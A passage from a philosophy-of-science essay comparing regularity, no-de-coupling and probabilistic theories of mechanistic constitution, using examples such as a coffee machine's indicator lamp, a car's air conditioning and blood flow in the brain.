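3. For each maximal set, switch its members on and off in different combinations and record whether the behaviour occurs. Everything else that matters to G has to stay the same (the homogeneity requirement).
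4. Reduce each set to the members that make a difference. These members, together with background factors that the experimenter holds fixed, form a minimally sufficient condition of G.

The basic version has five maximal sets: {F1, F2, F3}, {F1, F2, F5, F6}, {F3, F4}, {F4, F5, F6} and {F5, F7}. Every member of every set makes a difference, so all seven factors count as constituents, as they should. The seven factors together are not a minimally sufficient condition, because any one slice would be sufficient without the rest. Each slice therefore belongs to a separate list of alternative conditions for G.

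### An irrelevant chain and a dead end

Harbecke identifies two kinds of structure for which the method might give the wrong result. One is a causal chain that runs in the same place as the mechanism but does not affect the phenomenon. In his version, F1 and F2 produce F4, which produces F7 and thereby the behaviour, while F3 separately produces F6. In the coffee machine, F3 and F6 might now be a battery and the clock it powers. Switching either on or off makes no difference to the coffee, so only F1, F2, F4 and F7 count as constituents under the method.

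The definition can exclude the clock without the method, for the same reason that it excludes waste floating in the eye, but only if the two chains are independent. If one switch started both the clock and the brewing, and nothing else ever affected either, the clock would run exactly when the machine brewed.

The other structure, the dead end, has the same seven factors and connections as the basic version, except that F5 has no effects and F7 alone produces the behaviour. In the coffee machine, the current in the control circuit now lights an indicator lamp (F5) instead of opening a valve. The five maximal sets are the same as before. One of them, {F4, F5, F6}, consists of the hot water, the lamp and the pump. Whether or not the lamp is lit, coffee comes out when the water is hot and the pump is running, but not when the pump is off. The minimally sufficient condition is therefore "F4 and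 F6". The lamp is likewise redundant in the other two sets that include it, so the method doesn't count it as a constituent.

This test requires a dark lamp beside a running pump, or a lit lamp beside a pump that is off, but the same current operates both. In a footnote, Harbecke anticipates the objection that any manipulation of F5 has to go through F3 and will therefore change F6 as well. He replies that the experimenter changes F5 and F6 directly, for instance by unscrewing the lamp, and leaves their causes alone. He describes this as an assumption implicit in his main text.

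### The definition without the experiments

To see how much depends on the footnote, suppose nobody interferes with the machine and no part ever fails. Harbecke does not apply his definition to this case, and the result below is a new inference from his three clauses.

Only F1, F2 and F3 can vary freely, which gives eight kinds of run. Suppose also that there is no other way to brew coffee.

| Run | F1 (water) | F2 (heating) | F3 (current) | F4 (hot water) | F5 (lamp) | F6 (pump) | F7 (flow through coffee) | G (brewing) |
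|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The current, the lamp and the pump have identical columns. The condition "F1, F2 and F5" means that there is water in the boiler, the heating element is on and the lamp is lit. It holds only in run 1, where the machine brews, so it is sufficient for brewing. It is also minimal. Without the lamp it would also hold in run 2, without the heating element in run 3, and without the water in run 5, and the machine brews in none of these runs. The lamp therefore satisfies clause (i). Since the machine brews only in run 1, this one condition covers every case of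 brewing, so the list needs no other entry and clause (ii) is satisfied too.

Clause (iii) concerns place and time. The lamp satisfies the first half because it is inside the machine and lit while the machine brews. The second half requires the phenomenon to lie within the region that the whole condition fills. The water, the heating element and the lamp don't fill the region where brewing takes place, since the pump is somewhere else. But neither do the water, the heating element and the current, which Harbecke accepts as a slice. If background factors can fill the remaining space for that slice, they can also fill it for the lamp's condition.

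Given only undisturbed runs, the definition therefore counts the indicator lamp as a constituent of brewing coffee, because the table would show the same eight runs if F5 were the outlet valve, which is indispensable, instead of the lamp, which is a dead end. Baumgartner's car and his city with two power stations likewise produce the same combinations as each other.

Clause (ii) doesn't favour the pump over the lamp, even though "F1, F2 and F6" would also be a complete list, because a factor only has to belong to some minimal list. The definition can't easily be stricter. "F1, F2 and F3", "F4 and F6" and "F7" also hold in run 1 and in no other. If the definition excluded the lamp by allowing only one of these lists, it would also exclude at least half of the six genuine constituents.

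Suppose that someone unscrews the lamp and the machine brews without it. "F1, F2 and F5" then no longer covers every case of brewing. Covering the new run requires a condition that includes the current, the pump or the flow of hot water through the coffee. Such a condition also covers the runs in which the lamp is lit, so clause (ii) removes the lamp. A single run without the lamp is enough, even if the lamp has just burnt out. If someone instead powered the lamp from a battery while the pump was off, "F1, F2 and F5" would not be sufficient for brewing.

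### Earlier statements of the theory

The other main statements of the regularity theory offer little help with the lamp. *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (Harbecke 2010), the original paper, already built the theory on minimally necessary lists of minimally sufficient conditions and applied it to spatial learning in rats. *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels* (Harbecke 2014) explains why each part of the definition is there, but none of the reasons concerns by-products. The second half of clause (iii), for instance, prevents the odd result that a rat's learning takes place partly outside the rat when no part of the mechanism is outside it. It also provides a criterion for when a phenomenon reduces to its mechanism.

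Couch doesn't discuss common causes or correlated side effects either, nor does he consider what happens if his idle part D always accompanies a part that does play a role. He defines a relevant part as one that was necessary on the occasion, but says only that some suitable account of "necessary" must exist. How his theory treats the lamp depends on that account. If a part is necessary when the capacity would not have occurred without it, the lamp is irrelevant, but because of a counterfactual rather than a regularity. If necessity is a matter of regularities, Couch faces the same difficulty as Harbecke.

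### Which runs count

Harbecke could answer that he meant his definition to cover more than undisturbed runs. He would then have to say which other runs it covers, and each of the obvious answers raises a problem.

One answer is that the definition covers every run that ever takes place, whatever brings it about. The definition then stays extensional apart from parthood, and interventions are just a convenient way to produce informative runs. But whether the lamp is a constituent would depend on whether such a lamp ever fails while the machine is brewing, just as the status of the Manchester hooter depended on when fire drills took place. A by-product in the brain would also count as a constituent if no injury, drug or experiment ever separated it from its cause.

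The other answer is that possible runs count as well, but not all of them are informative. If the pump's current ran through the indicator lamp, unscrewing the lamp would stop the pump and the coffee, and the lamp would look indispensable. For a fair test, the experimenter has to change the lamp while leaving the current and the pump as they were. Harbecke's footnote covers this with the word "directly", but directness is a causal notion, since it concerns the routes by which a change has its effects.

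It is also close to an *ideal intervention*, which Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on one factor can affect a second only through the first. Harbecke had argued that this doesn't work between a part and a whole. If someone injects a drug that blocks certain receptors in a rat's brain, and the rat then fails to learn its way around, he thinks there is no fact about whether the drug affected the learning directly or only through the receptors, because the two occupy the same region. The lamp and the pump are separate parts, so this objection doesn't apply to the interventions in his footnote, and he can rely on them without contradicting himself. But if the definition needs those interventions to exclude the lamp, it no longer explains constitution by regularities and parthood alone.

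### Causal knowledge in the method

The method also requires causal knowledge earlier, because finding the slices requires knowing which factors are effects of which. Harbecke concedes that he provides no way to obtain this knowledge and calls this a weakness of his account. He suggests that regularity theories of causation, such as Baumgartner's, could fill the gap. He expects probabilistic and interventionist theories to be less useful, but he gives a reason only for the probabilistic ones, which is that different slices of one mechanism might make the same behaviour more or less likely. Interventionist theories, however, define the kind of direct change that his footnote needs.

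Baumgartner's theory does not help with the undisturbed machine. The lamp has only one cause, like the London factory's hooter in the example with the backup whistle, and the theory cannot be used to distinguish cause from effect without a second cause. Such a second cause might also separate the lamp from the pump, and the definition of constitution lacked a factor that does this. Adding a regularity theory of causation would therefore not remove the need for a separating factor.

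Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt, in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, turn the regularity theory of constitution into a computer program. It takes a table of present and absent factors, and each factor's level, and returns all the mechanistic models that fit. If several factors on one level always occur together, the program tries every way of linking them into a connected structure that has no circles and gives each factor at most one direct cause. For the current, the lamp and the pump, these rules allow nine arrangements. In one, the current operates both the lamp and the pump, and in another, the current lights the lamp and the lamp drives the pump. A researcher who already knew some of the causal connections could rule out many such models, but Mierau and colleagues point out that this knowledge is "precisely the kind of information that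 the algorithm is supposed to explicate".

Harbecke's critics, including the philosopher Lorenzo Casini, have argued that his method adds nothing once the causal connections are known. Harbecke concedes that researchers could identify the constituents without further tests if they knew all the causal connections in a mechanism and knew that varying each part under controlled conditions changed the behaviour. But he replies that researchers almost never know this much. His method requires only that they know which of the factors under test are causally independent of one another. For a test of a single factor, such as the oxytocin experiment by Domes and colleagues, they need no causal knowledge at all.

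The reply is fair for single factors but less convincing for the dead end. To put the lamp in one set with the pump, and in another with the flow of hot water through the coffee, researchers must already know that the lamp affects neither. They must also know that it doesn't heat the water, so they already know that it has no effect on any of the other six parts. They then only need to find out whether it affects the coffee in the cup by a route of its own, as a valve would, and this looks like an ordinary causal question.

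Harbecke would dispute that description. He argues that the constituents of a cognitive phenomenon may be too fine-grained to count as causes of a person's behaviour, even if the behaviour depends on them. His argument assumes that causes must match their effects in grain. He says only that this condition, known as *proportionality*, may be a key criterion for causation. Even if it is, the test of F5 is still whether the behaviour depends on F5 when the other parts stay the same.

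### What homogeneity can do

Harbecke uses the dead end again to answer an objection about *fat-handed* interventions, which affect two things by separate routes. Baumgartner and Casini argue in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* that any intervention that changes both a part and the phenomenon is fat-handed, because neither causes the other. The intervention alone could then explain both changes, so they hold that the experiment can't show conclusively that the part is a constituent, even if the experimenter has controlled every other relevant factor perfectly.

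In reply, Harbecke supposes that someone intervenes on F5 and G changes. Since F5 is a dead end, the intervention must have changed G in some other way. G can't change unless at least one of its constituents does, so one of the other six factors must have changed too. The two situations then differed in more than F5, which violates homogeneity, so the method allows no conclusion. An experimenter who overlooked the other change might wrongly conclude that F5 was a constituent, but Harbecke would not count this as a fault in the method.

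Given his premise, this is a good answer to the charge that fat-handed interventions make the test useless. If every other constituent stays the same and G still changes, the factor the experimenter altered must be a constituent. But it is hard to know that every other constituent has stayed the same. Harbecke accepts that this knowledge is always inductive, since any real experiment has too many possible confounders to control.

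Homogeneity also explains why the method and the definition treat the lamp differently. Suppose a researcher compares run 1, in which the lamp is lit and the machine brews, with run 2, in which neither happens. The pump also differs between the two runs, so they are not homogeneous, and the researcher cannot use the method to draw any conclusion about the lamp. Harbecke's definition does not require homogeneity, and it implies, given the undisturbed runs, that the lamp is a constituent. He could not simply add the requirement to the definition. As Baumgartner and Casini describe it, the situations must be alike in the phenomenon's other constituents. An experimenter can work with provisional assumptions about what those are, but a definition of constitution that mentioned them would be circular.

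## A car's air conditioning and its ashtray

Harbecke's definition depends only on what occurs together and where, so it counts the indicator lamp as a constituent. Baumgartner and Casini instead propose a theory that depends on the causes of the phenomenon, which they introduce with a car cruising along a road. The running engine, the transmission that carries its momentum to the axle, and the turning wheels are constituents of the cruise. The engine also drives the air conditioning, which does nothing to move the car and is therefore a sterile effect. The ashtray is an isolated part, with no causal connection to the parts that move the car.

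The air conditioning, the ashtray and the engine are all inside the car. Baumgartner and Casini use a thin notion of parthood, on which one activity is part of another if it takes place within the space and time the other occupies. By this standard, the air conditioning's running is as much a part of the car's cruising as the engine's running is.

Requiring that a part's behavior correlate with the car's cruising doesn't exclude the air conditioning or the ashtray either. Starting the engine sets both the air conditioning and the car going, and turning it off stops both. Even the ashtray can change along with the cruising, since a crash may warp the ashtray and stop the car.

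### Four conditions

The theory assumes that the cruise can't change unless at least one of its constituents does. Braking slows both the wheels and the cruise. The wheels don't cause the cruise to slow, because their turning is part of the cruise. Baumgartner and Casini therefore describe braking as a common cause of both changes. Mutual manipulability required an ideal intervention on the whole that changes a part. On the new theory, constituents are parts for which no such intervention is possible, because whatever changes the whole also changes some constituent by a separate route.

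Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, state the no-de-coupling theory in terms of variables, which are like factors but can take more than two values, as speed does. A part is a constituent if and only if, for some choice of variables, it belongs to a set of parts that meets four conditions:

- *Parthood*: whenever the activities in the set occur, they are part of an instance of the phenomenon.
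- *Coupling*: every cause of the phenomenon among the chosen variables is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- *Minimality*: if any member is removed, the remaining set no longer satisfies coupling.
- *No de-coupling*: coupling still holds however many further variables one adds.

The set of all five parts of the car satisfies parthood and coupling, but not minimality. Coupling still holds without the ashtray, because a crash that stops the car also changes the engine or the wheels. It also holds without the air conditioning, because anything that changes both the air conditioning and the cruise does so through the engine, which is still in the set. Neither part satisfies coupling alone, because braking changes the cruise but leaves the air conditioning running, and most things that stop a car don't change the ashtray.

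The last condition excludes sets that satisfy coupling only because someone has considered too few causes. Suppose an accident investigator lists only one cause of a change in the cruise, a crash that also warps the ashtray. The ashtray alone then satisfies coupling, and it satisfies minimality because without it the set would be empty. If the investigator adds the brake pedal, coupling fails, because braking slows the car but doesn't change the ashtray. Similarly, the air conditioning would satisfy coupling if the ignition key were the only cause listed, and adding the brake pedal would exclude it too. A set that includes the wheels still satisfies coupling after the brake pedal is added. The condition resembles Baumgartner's requirement that a cause remain in a minimal theory under every enlargement of the factor frame.

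### An air conditioner that always runs with the engine

So far the air conditioning has been redundant because the engine was in the set. But a part is a constituent if it belongs to any set that meets the four conditions, so we also have to consider sets without the engine. Suppose the air conditioning has no switch and runs exactly when the engine does. Could it then replace the engine in a set with the transmission and the wheels? Baumgartner and Casini don't discuss this variant, so the answer below is an inference from their conditions.

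The table lists three causes of a change in the cruise and shows how each one reaches the parts.

| Cause | Engine | Transmission | Wheels | Air conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the ignition key | directly | through the engine | through the engine and transmission | through the engine |
| Shifting into neutral | not at all | directly | through the transmission | not at all |
| Braking with the clutch pressed | not at all | not at all | directly | not at all |

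The answer depends on whether coupling includes causes that reach a part only through another part. In ordinary usage it would, since turning the key causes the wheels to turn. But then the wheels satisfy coupling on their own, because all three causes change them, so the set of engine, transmission and wheels isn't minimal. This is like the causal chain problem, where pruning keeps only the last link.

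On this reading, the engine can be a constituent only if it belongs to some set without the wheels. The other parts in that set, such as the gear selector and the brake pads, would have to respond to the causes that bypass the engine. The air conditioning could replace the engine in the set, because the key changes both. To distinguish the engine from the air conditioning, we would need a cause that changes the cruise through the engine without changing the air conditioning or the other members of the set. The accelerator would be such a cause if the air conditioning ran at a constant rate. If the air conditioning sped up and slowed down with the engine, there might be no such cause.

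Baumgartner and Casini exclude the air conditioning because its common causes with the cruise always act on it through the engine. This suggests a stricter reading, on which coupling includes only causes that reach a part without passing through another part of the car. The engine, the transmission and the wheels each have one such cause in the table, so the set of all three is minimal, but the air conditioning has none. If it replaces the engine, no member of the set responds directly to the key, and coupling fails, however closely the air conditioning follows the engine. Someone who left the engine off the list might think that the key acts on the air conditioning directly, but adding the engine would correct this.

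The stricter reading has a drawback. A longer list would include the starter motor, through which turning the key starts the engine. The set would then have to include the starter motor to satisfy coupling, although it does nothing once the car is moving.

This solution also requires knowing that the engine drives the air conditioning and not the reverse. Cutting the belt between them would show this, since the engine would keep running and the air conditioning would stop. But it wouldn't break the coupling, because it wouldn't change the cruise.

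Harbecke's definition counts this air conditioning as a constituent, like the lamp in the undisturbed coffee machine, unless it or the engine runs without the other on some actual journey. The no-de-coupling theory, on its stricter reading, needs only the fact that the engine drives the air conditioning. On Woodward's theory of causation, whether the engine drives it depends on what would happen if someone cut the belt, even if nobody ever does.

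The no-de-coupling theory has this advantage because its definition relies on the notion of a cause, which a regularity theorist wants to explain in terms of regularities. If Baumgartner's own regularity theory of causation supplied the causal facts, inseparable by-products would raise the same problem for that theory.

Baumgartner and Casini also count both kidneys as constituents of regulating blood concentration, because each belongs to some minimal set, though possibly not the same one.

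The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedal arms in place, is a more doubtful case. Baumgartner and Casini argue that it is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement because the two have no common causes. Yet they also say that rust and dust can impair the bracket, and that the bracket influences the movement. If so, rust seems to be the kind of common cause they deny.

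### Screening off the air conditioning

In 2017 the philosopher Alexander Gebharter proposed using probabilities to identify constituents. One variable *screens off* a second from a third if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't help us predict the third. Suppose the air conditioning has its switch back, and engines sometimes idle in parked cars. Cars with the air conditioning on are more likely to be moving than cars with it off, because it runs only when the engine does. But if drivers use the air conditioning equally often when driving and when idling, then among cars with running engines, the same share is moving whether it is on or off. The engine therefore screens off the air conditioning from the cruise, which suggests that the air conditioning isn't a constituent.

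Gebharter applies the PC algorithm, a procedure for finding causes in data. It links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent given some set of the others. Finally, it works out the direction of some of the remaining links. Gebharter treats constitution as a special kind of direct causation, in which all the constituents together fully determine the phenomenon. If a link between a part and the whole remains at the end, the part is a constituent.

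In the hard variant, where the air conditioning runs exactly when the engine does, this test doesn't favour the engine. We can infer from either one whether the other is running, so each screens off the other from the cruise. Even in the ordinary car, the engine may fail the test, because once we know that the wheels are turning on the road, learning that the engine is running adds little information about whether the car is moving.

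Casini and Baumgartner, in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, trace such failures to the algorithm's assumption of *faithfulness*, which is that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. Exceptionless dependence often violates this assumption. If variable A fixes B and B fixes C, then A screens off C from B, although B is the direct cause of C, and the algorithm would remove the genuine link between B and C.

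Gebharter recognises this problem and restricts the procedure to two levels, a whole and its parts, excluding the parts of those parts. Casini and Baumgartner reply with an amplifier that has two transistors in series. The first transistor doubles a 2-volt input to 4 volts, a gain of 2 volts, and the second quadruples that to 16 volts, a gain of 12 volts. The phenomenon is the total gain, 14 volts. There are only two levels here, but any two of the three gains fix the remaining one. We can calculate the first transistor's gain from the total and the second transistor's gain, so the input signal adds no information about it. The algorithm would therefore remove the link between the input and the first transistor, even though the input drives that transistor.

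Casini and Baumgartner simulated an amplifier of this kind 1,000 times, with 10,000 observations each time, in *Constitution and Causal Roles*, an earlier version of the paper. When the transistors determined the total gain exactly, 16.4 per cent of the links the algorithm reported were false, compared with 1.5 per cent when random noise made the relationship inexact. The algorithm correctly identified the first transistor as a constituent in 51 per cent of the runs and the second in only 26 per cent.

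These error rates are based on Gebharter's assumption that the total gain has no causes or effects of its own. On the more usual view that it has some, the share of false links falls from 16.4 to 2.9 per cent. Casini and Baumgartner don't think this saves the method, because they attribute the improvement to statistical tests that failed to detect independences in the data.

In *How PC Can Discover “Constitution”*, Glymour, Ramsey and Wang defend the algorithm, arguing that composition is usually deterministic in only one direction. Sulfuric acid, for example, must contain sulfur, but sulfur can be present without the acid. They prove that when a composite is present exactly when all its constituents are, the algorithm finds those constituents, provided that they are suitably independent of one another and no common causes are missing from the data.

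They also report that a modified version of the algorithm, which looked for carbonate minerals in rocks from the Mojave Desert by analysing reflected light, agreed with experts on 15 of 20 samples. But that task was to find out what a rock contains. In the car example, we already know that the car contains an ashtray, and the question is whether the ashtray matters to the cruise.

Glymour and colleagues concede that Casini and Baumgartner are right about the amplifier. They advise against including a variable that is an exact function of others and then conditioning on it. But here that variable is the total gain, so leaving it out removes the phenomenon whose constituents the researcher wants to find.

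Casini and Baumgartner's proposal in the earlier version avoids this by analysing the data twice, once with the phenomenon but not its parts, and once with the parts but not the phenomenon. A part counts as a constituent if it lies on a causal path from the phenomenon's characteristic causes to its characteristic effects. In the car, the engine lies on the path from the accelerator to the arrival at the destination, while the air conditioning is on a side branch and the ashtray is on no path. In the simulated amplifier, only 1.4 per cent of the links reported among the parts and the surrounding variables were false.

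This criterion is only a sufficient condition, however, so it can confirm that the engine is a constituent but can't show that the air conditioning isn't. It also helps little with the hard variant, because the algorithm can't determine which of two perfectly matched parts lies on the path.

### Why no experiment is decisive

Baumgartner and Casini accept that no finite number of experiments can prove that a part is a constituent. They think experiments can prove causation, at least under ideal conditions. An experimenter can change a suspected cause while keeping the effect's other causes fixed, and can block the effect after the cause has occurred, because causal influence takes time. Nobody can separate a cruise from the working of the car's parts in this way, so any experiment that changes both is fat-handed, and its result doesn't show whether the parts constitute the cruise or merely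 change alongside it.

To choose between these possibilities, researchers have to look for a cause of the cruise that leaves every part in the proposed set unchanged. Finding one rules out that set. Baumgartner and Casini think that researchers who repeatedly fail to find one under varied conditions may infer constitution as the best explanation of their failure. There is no general rule for how many attempts are enough, because the number depends on things like how much researchers already know about the mechanism.

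One objection to this reasoning is that if constitution just is an unbreakable coupling between a phenomenon and a minimal set of its parts, it can't explain why the coupling is unbreakable. The assumption that a phenomenon can't change without a change in its constituents does explain this, but it was a premise of the theory from the start.

Showing that a part is not a constituent also requires an inductive step. A cause that bypasses a proposed set rules out the set as a whole, but any member might still belong to another set that meets the conditions. Even the conclusion that the ashtray is not a constituent is therefore provisional. This uncertainty matters less for the ashtray than for a newly discovered protein in a nerve cell, because we already know a great deal about how cars work.

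### Memory research as a test

Baumgartner and Casini left open whether their theory matches what scientists do. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, compare the theory with research on *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between nerve cells after rapid electrical stimulation. Many neuroscientists have proposed this increase as a mechanism of memory, and experimenters have repeatedly tested whether learning can occur without it.

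In a 1986 experiment, Morris and colleagues gave rats AP5, a drug that blocks long-term potentiation, and found that the rats had trouble learning to navigate a water maze. According to the mutual manipulability account, this result and an experiment in the other direction, such as recording potentiation while rats learn, would be enough to establish constitution. But neuroscientists kept testing the connection. In 1995, Bannerman and colleagues found that rats already trained in one water maze could learn another in a different room, even though the drug still blocked potentiation. The drug may have made the task harder for untrained rats in some other way, such as by impairing their movement.

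Other methods also gave mixed results. Castro and colleagues reported in 1989 that rats couldn't learn a spatial task normally after electrical stimulation had maximally strengthened the connections in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. In 1993, Jeffery and Morris found that animals with more potentiation learned better. Some genetically altered mice learned a water maze even though experimenters could not induce potentiation in them. But mice that lacked the relevant receptors in only one part of the hippocampus showed neither potentiation nor normal spatial learning. Şerban and Holm consider this some of the most stable evidence for a connection, but not proof of constitution.

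They conclude that the no-de-coupling theory describes this research better than mutual manipulability does. It explains why neuroscientists kept looking for ways to separate learning from potentiation, and why successful separations made some of them doubt that potentiation is the mechanism of memory.

The history gives less reason to prefer the no-de-coupling theory to Harbecke's. If a rat learns without potentiation, a regularity theorist also has to revise any list of conditions that implies learning always involves potentiation. Researchers might also repeat such experiments simply because drugs have side effects, whatever they think constitution is. Şerban and Holm themselves say that their theory describes experiments in less detail than Harbecke's rules of inference, though they think it avoids the general problems of regularity theories of causation. They leave open which theory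 describes neuroscience more accurately.

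## Blood flow during mental tasks

It is easy to check whether a theory classifies a car's air conditioning correctly, because everyone knows what it does, but in the brain it is often unclear whether a part that accompanies a phenomenon also contributes to it. Blood flow is the best-known example. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a common way to observe the working human brain, records changes in the blood's oxygen content rather than the signals of nerve cells. These changes reliably follow when part of the brain becomes more active. The oxytocin experiment that Harbecke uses relied on fMRI, so the "activation" in his table was, strictly speaking, a change in blood oxygen.

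In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver treats changes in blood flow as mere correlates of a mental task. Baumgartner and Casini quote his reason, that a person could still perform the task if someone prevented the increase in blood flow. This is a prediction about an experiment, and a regularity theory can't use it unless the experiment, or something like it, takes place.

### How nerve cells increase blood flow

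Small arteries called arterioles carry blood into the brain's tissue, and muscle cells in their walls control their width. When nerve cells (neurons) become active, they and the cells around them release substances such as nitric oxide, which relax this muscle. The arterioles widen and more blood flows in. The increase begins about half a second after a stimulus and peaks after three to five seconds, even if the stimulus lasts less than a second.

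*Synaptic-like transmission between neural axons and arteriolar smooth muscle cells drives cerebral neurovascular coupling* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct connection in mice. Some nerve fibres reach the muscle cells of an arteriole. The ending of such a fibre can split in two, with the larger part signalling to another neuron and the smaller part to the arteriole. Zhang and colleagues counted 491 contacts between nerve endings and muscle cells along three arterioles. Many of the fibres release the messenger glutamate. When the researchers removed part of a glutamate receptor from the muscle cells alone, stimulating the animals' whiskers increased blood flow less than usual. The split ending has the same layout as Harbecke's dead end, where one current operates both the pump and the indicator lamp.

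The extra blood also seems to carry more oxygen than the neurons need. According to the review *Challenges of Investigating Compartmentalized Brain Energy Metabolism Using Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy*, early studies of visual and touch stimulation found that oxygen use rose by only 6 per cent, while blood flow and glucose use rose by 40 to 55 per cent. This surplus raises the oxygen level of the blood in an active region, and the scanner detects that rise.

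### What the regularities imply

Suppose that recognising a face occurs if and only if certain neurons fire and their connections to the rest of the brain are intact. Suppose also that blood flow near these neurons rises when and only when they fire. Then "blood flow rises and the connections are intact" is sufficient for recognising the face. Neither member is redundant, and the condition covers every case of recognition. The increase in blood flow therefore satisfies the first two clauses of Harbecke's definition, as the lamp did.

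The third clause requires the increase in blood flow to take place within the phenomenon. If recognising a face takes a third of a second, it is over before the delayed increase begins, so the clause excludes the increase. But if the task is to study a list of words for a minute, blood flow in the same tissue is higher for nearly the whole minute, and the clause doesn't exclude it. It would be odd if blood flow were a constituent of long mental tasks but not of short ones.

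In reality, blood flow and neural activity don't always go together. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that vessels often respond to stimuli that barely excite the neurons nearby. Breathing extra carbon dioxide also widens the brain's vessels. Blood flow is therefore like the original Manchester hooter, which either the time of day or a fire drill could set off. "Blood flow rises and there is no extra carbon dioxide" may still be minimally sufficient for recognition, but it doesn't cover the case of someone who recognises a face while breathing extra carbon dioxide. Neural firing covers that case and all the others, so clause (ii) removes blood flow from the list. Such cases must be common, since holding one's breath also raises carbon dioxide.

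A regularity theorist can therefore exclude blood flow without Craver's experiment, as long as the factor is simply "blood flow rises". Someone could instead choose the factor "blood flow rises because the neurons fire", which by definition never occurs without the firing. The theorist could exclude that factor only if there were cases in which the neurons fire and blood flow doesn't respond.

### Reducing the increase

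An experiment on 24 rats came close to producing such cases. The researchers stimulated the rats' forepaws and measured blood flow and oxygen use through a window in the skull, over the part of the cortex that responds to touch. They used drugs to block five of the chemical routes by which active neurons widen arterioles. This reduced the increase in blood flow by two-thirds but left the cortex's electrical response and the rise in oxygen use unchanged. The usual change in oxygen-poor haemoglobin, on which the fMRI signal depends, disappeared. A scanner might therefore have shown no activity, although the neurons responded as before.

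This supports Craver's prediction, but the rats were not performing a mental task, and a third of the increase remained. The researchers concluded that this third was enough to stop oxygen-poor haemoglobin from building up, and suggested that the other two thirds serve as a safety margin. The remaining third makes the result hard to interpret for a theory whose factors are either present or absent. The neurons responded without the factor if it is defined as a normal-sized rise in blood flow, but the experiment never removed the factor if it is defined as any rise at all.

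*Microglia modulate blood flow, neurovascular coupling, and hypoperfusion via purinergic actions* reports a weaker separation by a different method. Stimulating the whiskers increased blood volume 28 per cent less in mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells, than in normal mice. The researchers recorded from 42 neurons in normal mice and 41 in mice without microglia, and concluded that changes in the neurons' responses didn't explain the difference.

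### Does blood flow affect neurons?

Moore and Cao (2008), in *The hemo-neural hypothesis*, start from the same surplus of blood but propose that blood flow helps the brain process information by adjusting how strongly local circuits respond. This could affect how well an animal detects a stimulus or distinguishes it from another. Blood might adjust the circuits by delivering substances that diffuse into the tissue, or by changing the temperature of neurons or the pressure on them. It might also act through astrocytes, support cells that surround the vessels and can influence neurons.

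Some evidence suggests that blood vessels can affect neurons. The review *Vasculo-Neuronal Coupling and Neurovascular Coupling at the Neurovascular Unit* describes an experiment on slices of rat brain in which mechanically stimulating the cells that line blood vessels led to slow inhibitory currents in nearby neurons. It also describes people whose brains responded less strongly to sounds and images when they breathed 5 per cent carbon dioxide. However, carbon dioxide makes the tissue more acidic, which could affect neurons whether or not blood flow changes. *Spatial and temporal patterns of nitric oxide diffusion and degradation drive emergent cerebrovascular dynamics* (2020) mentions nitric oxide from vessel walls as a possible messenger, but adds that there is "no definitive candidate mechanism".

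Behavioural studies are also suggestive but hard to interpret. *Pharmacologically-induced neurovascular uncoupling is associated with cognitive impairment in mice* (2015) links drugs that weaken the blood-flow response to poorer cognition, contrary to what Craver's claim would lead one to expect. *Translational difficulties in establishing a pharmacologically induced neurovascular uncoupling model in rats* (2026) reports problems in creating a similar model in rats. In *Treatment with the mitochondrial‐targeted antioxidant peptide SS‐31 rescues neurovascular coupling responses*, two weeks of treatment improved both the blood-flow response and the spatial working memory of two-year-old mice. But the drug acts on mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, including neurons, so it may have improved memory by acting directly on neurons. Even if better blood flow did improve memory, it might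 have done so by keeping neurons healthy over the two weeks rather than by contributing to each act of remembering.

The hypothesis therefore remains open. A clear test would change the vessels without first changing the neurons. *3D optogenetic control of arteriole diameter in vivo* describes a way to do this in living mice using light to control the width of arterioles.

Moore and Cao could be right even if Craver's prediction is correct. A person might still recognise faces without the increase in blood flow, but a little more slowly or with more mistakes. This half of the mutual manipulability test requires only that changing the part changes the phenomenon in some way, so the increase would pass. Whether the increase is a mere correlate depends on whether the phenomenon is recognising a face at all or recognising it with a certain speed and accuracy.

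### The supply that keeps the tissue alive

These points apply only to the increase in blood flow during a task, not to the steady supply. *A Network Architecture for Bidirectional Neurovascular Coupling in Rat Whisker Barrel Cortex* notes that the brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body's weight but receives about a fifth of the blood the heart pumps, and that it has no significant store of energy. If the blood supply stops, the person loses consciousness within seconds and can't recognise anyone.

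Craver (2007) classes things like blood flow as *background conditions*, which a phenomenon may need although they are not part of its mechanism. One of his examples is the beating of the heart while a person completes a word from its first letters. The steady blood supply and the task-related increase each fail a different half of mutual manipulability. Cutting off the steady supply ends the task, but starting the task doesn't change that supply. Starting the task does raise blood flow above its resting level, but if Craver is right, preventing the rise doesn't affect the task.

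Harbecke's definition has no separate category for background conditions. Neurons that are already firing must have a blood supply, so the supply is redundant in any condition that includes the firing. But it isn't redundant in a condition that instead includes the signals from the eyes, because neurons without blood wouldn't respond to them. The blood supply can therefore belong to a minimally sufficient condition, as the heating element did in the coffee machine. A researcher can avoid this result by considering only living brains with a normal supply, but the definition doesn't require holding the supply fixed rather than, say, the signals from the eyes.

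### Why interventions on a phenomenon are fat-handed

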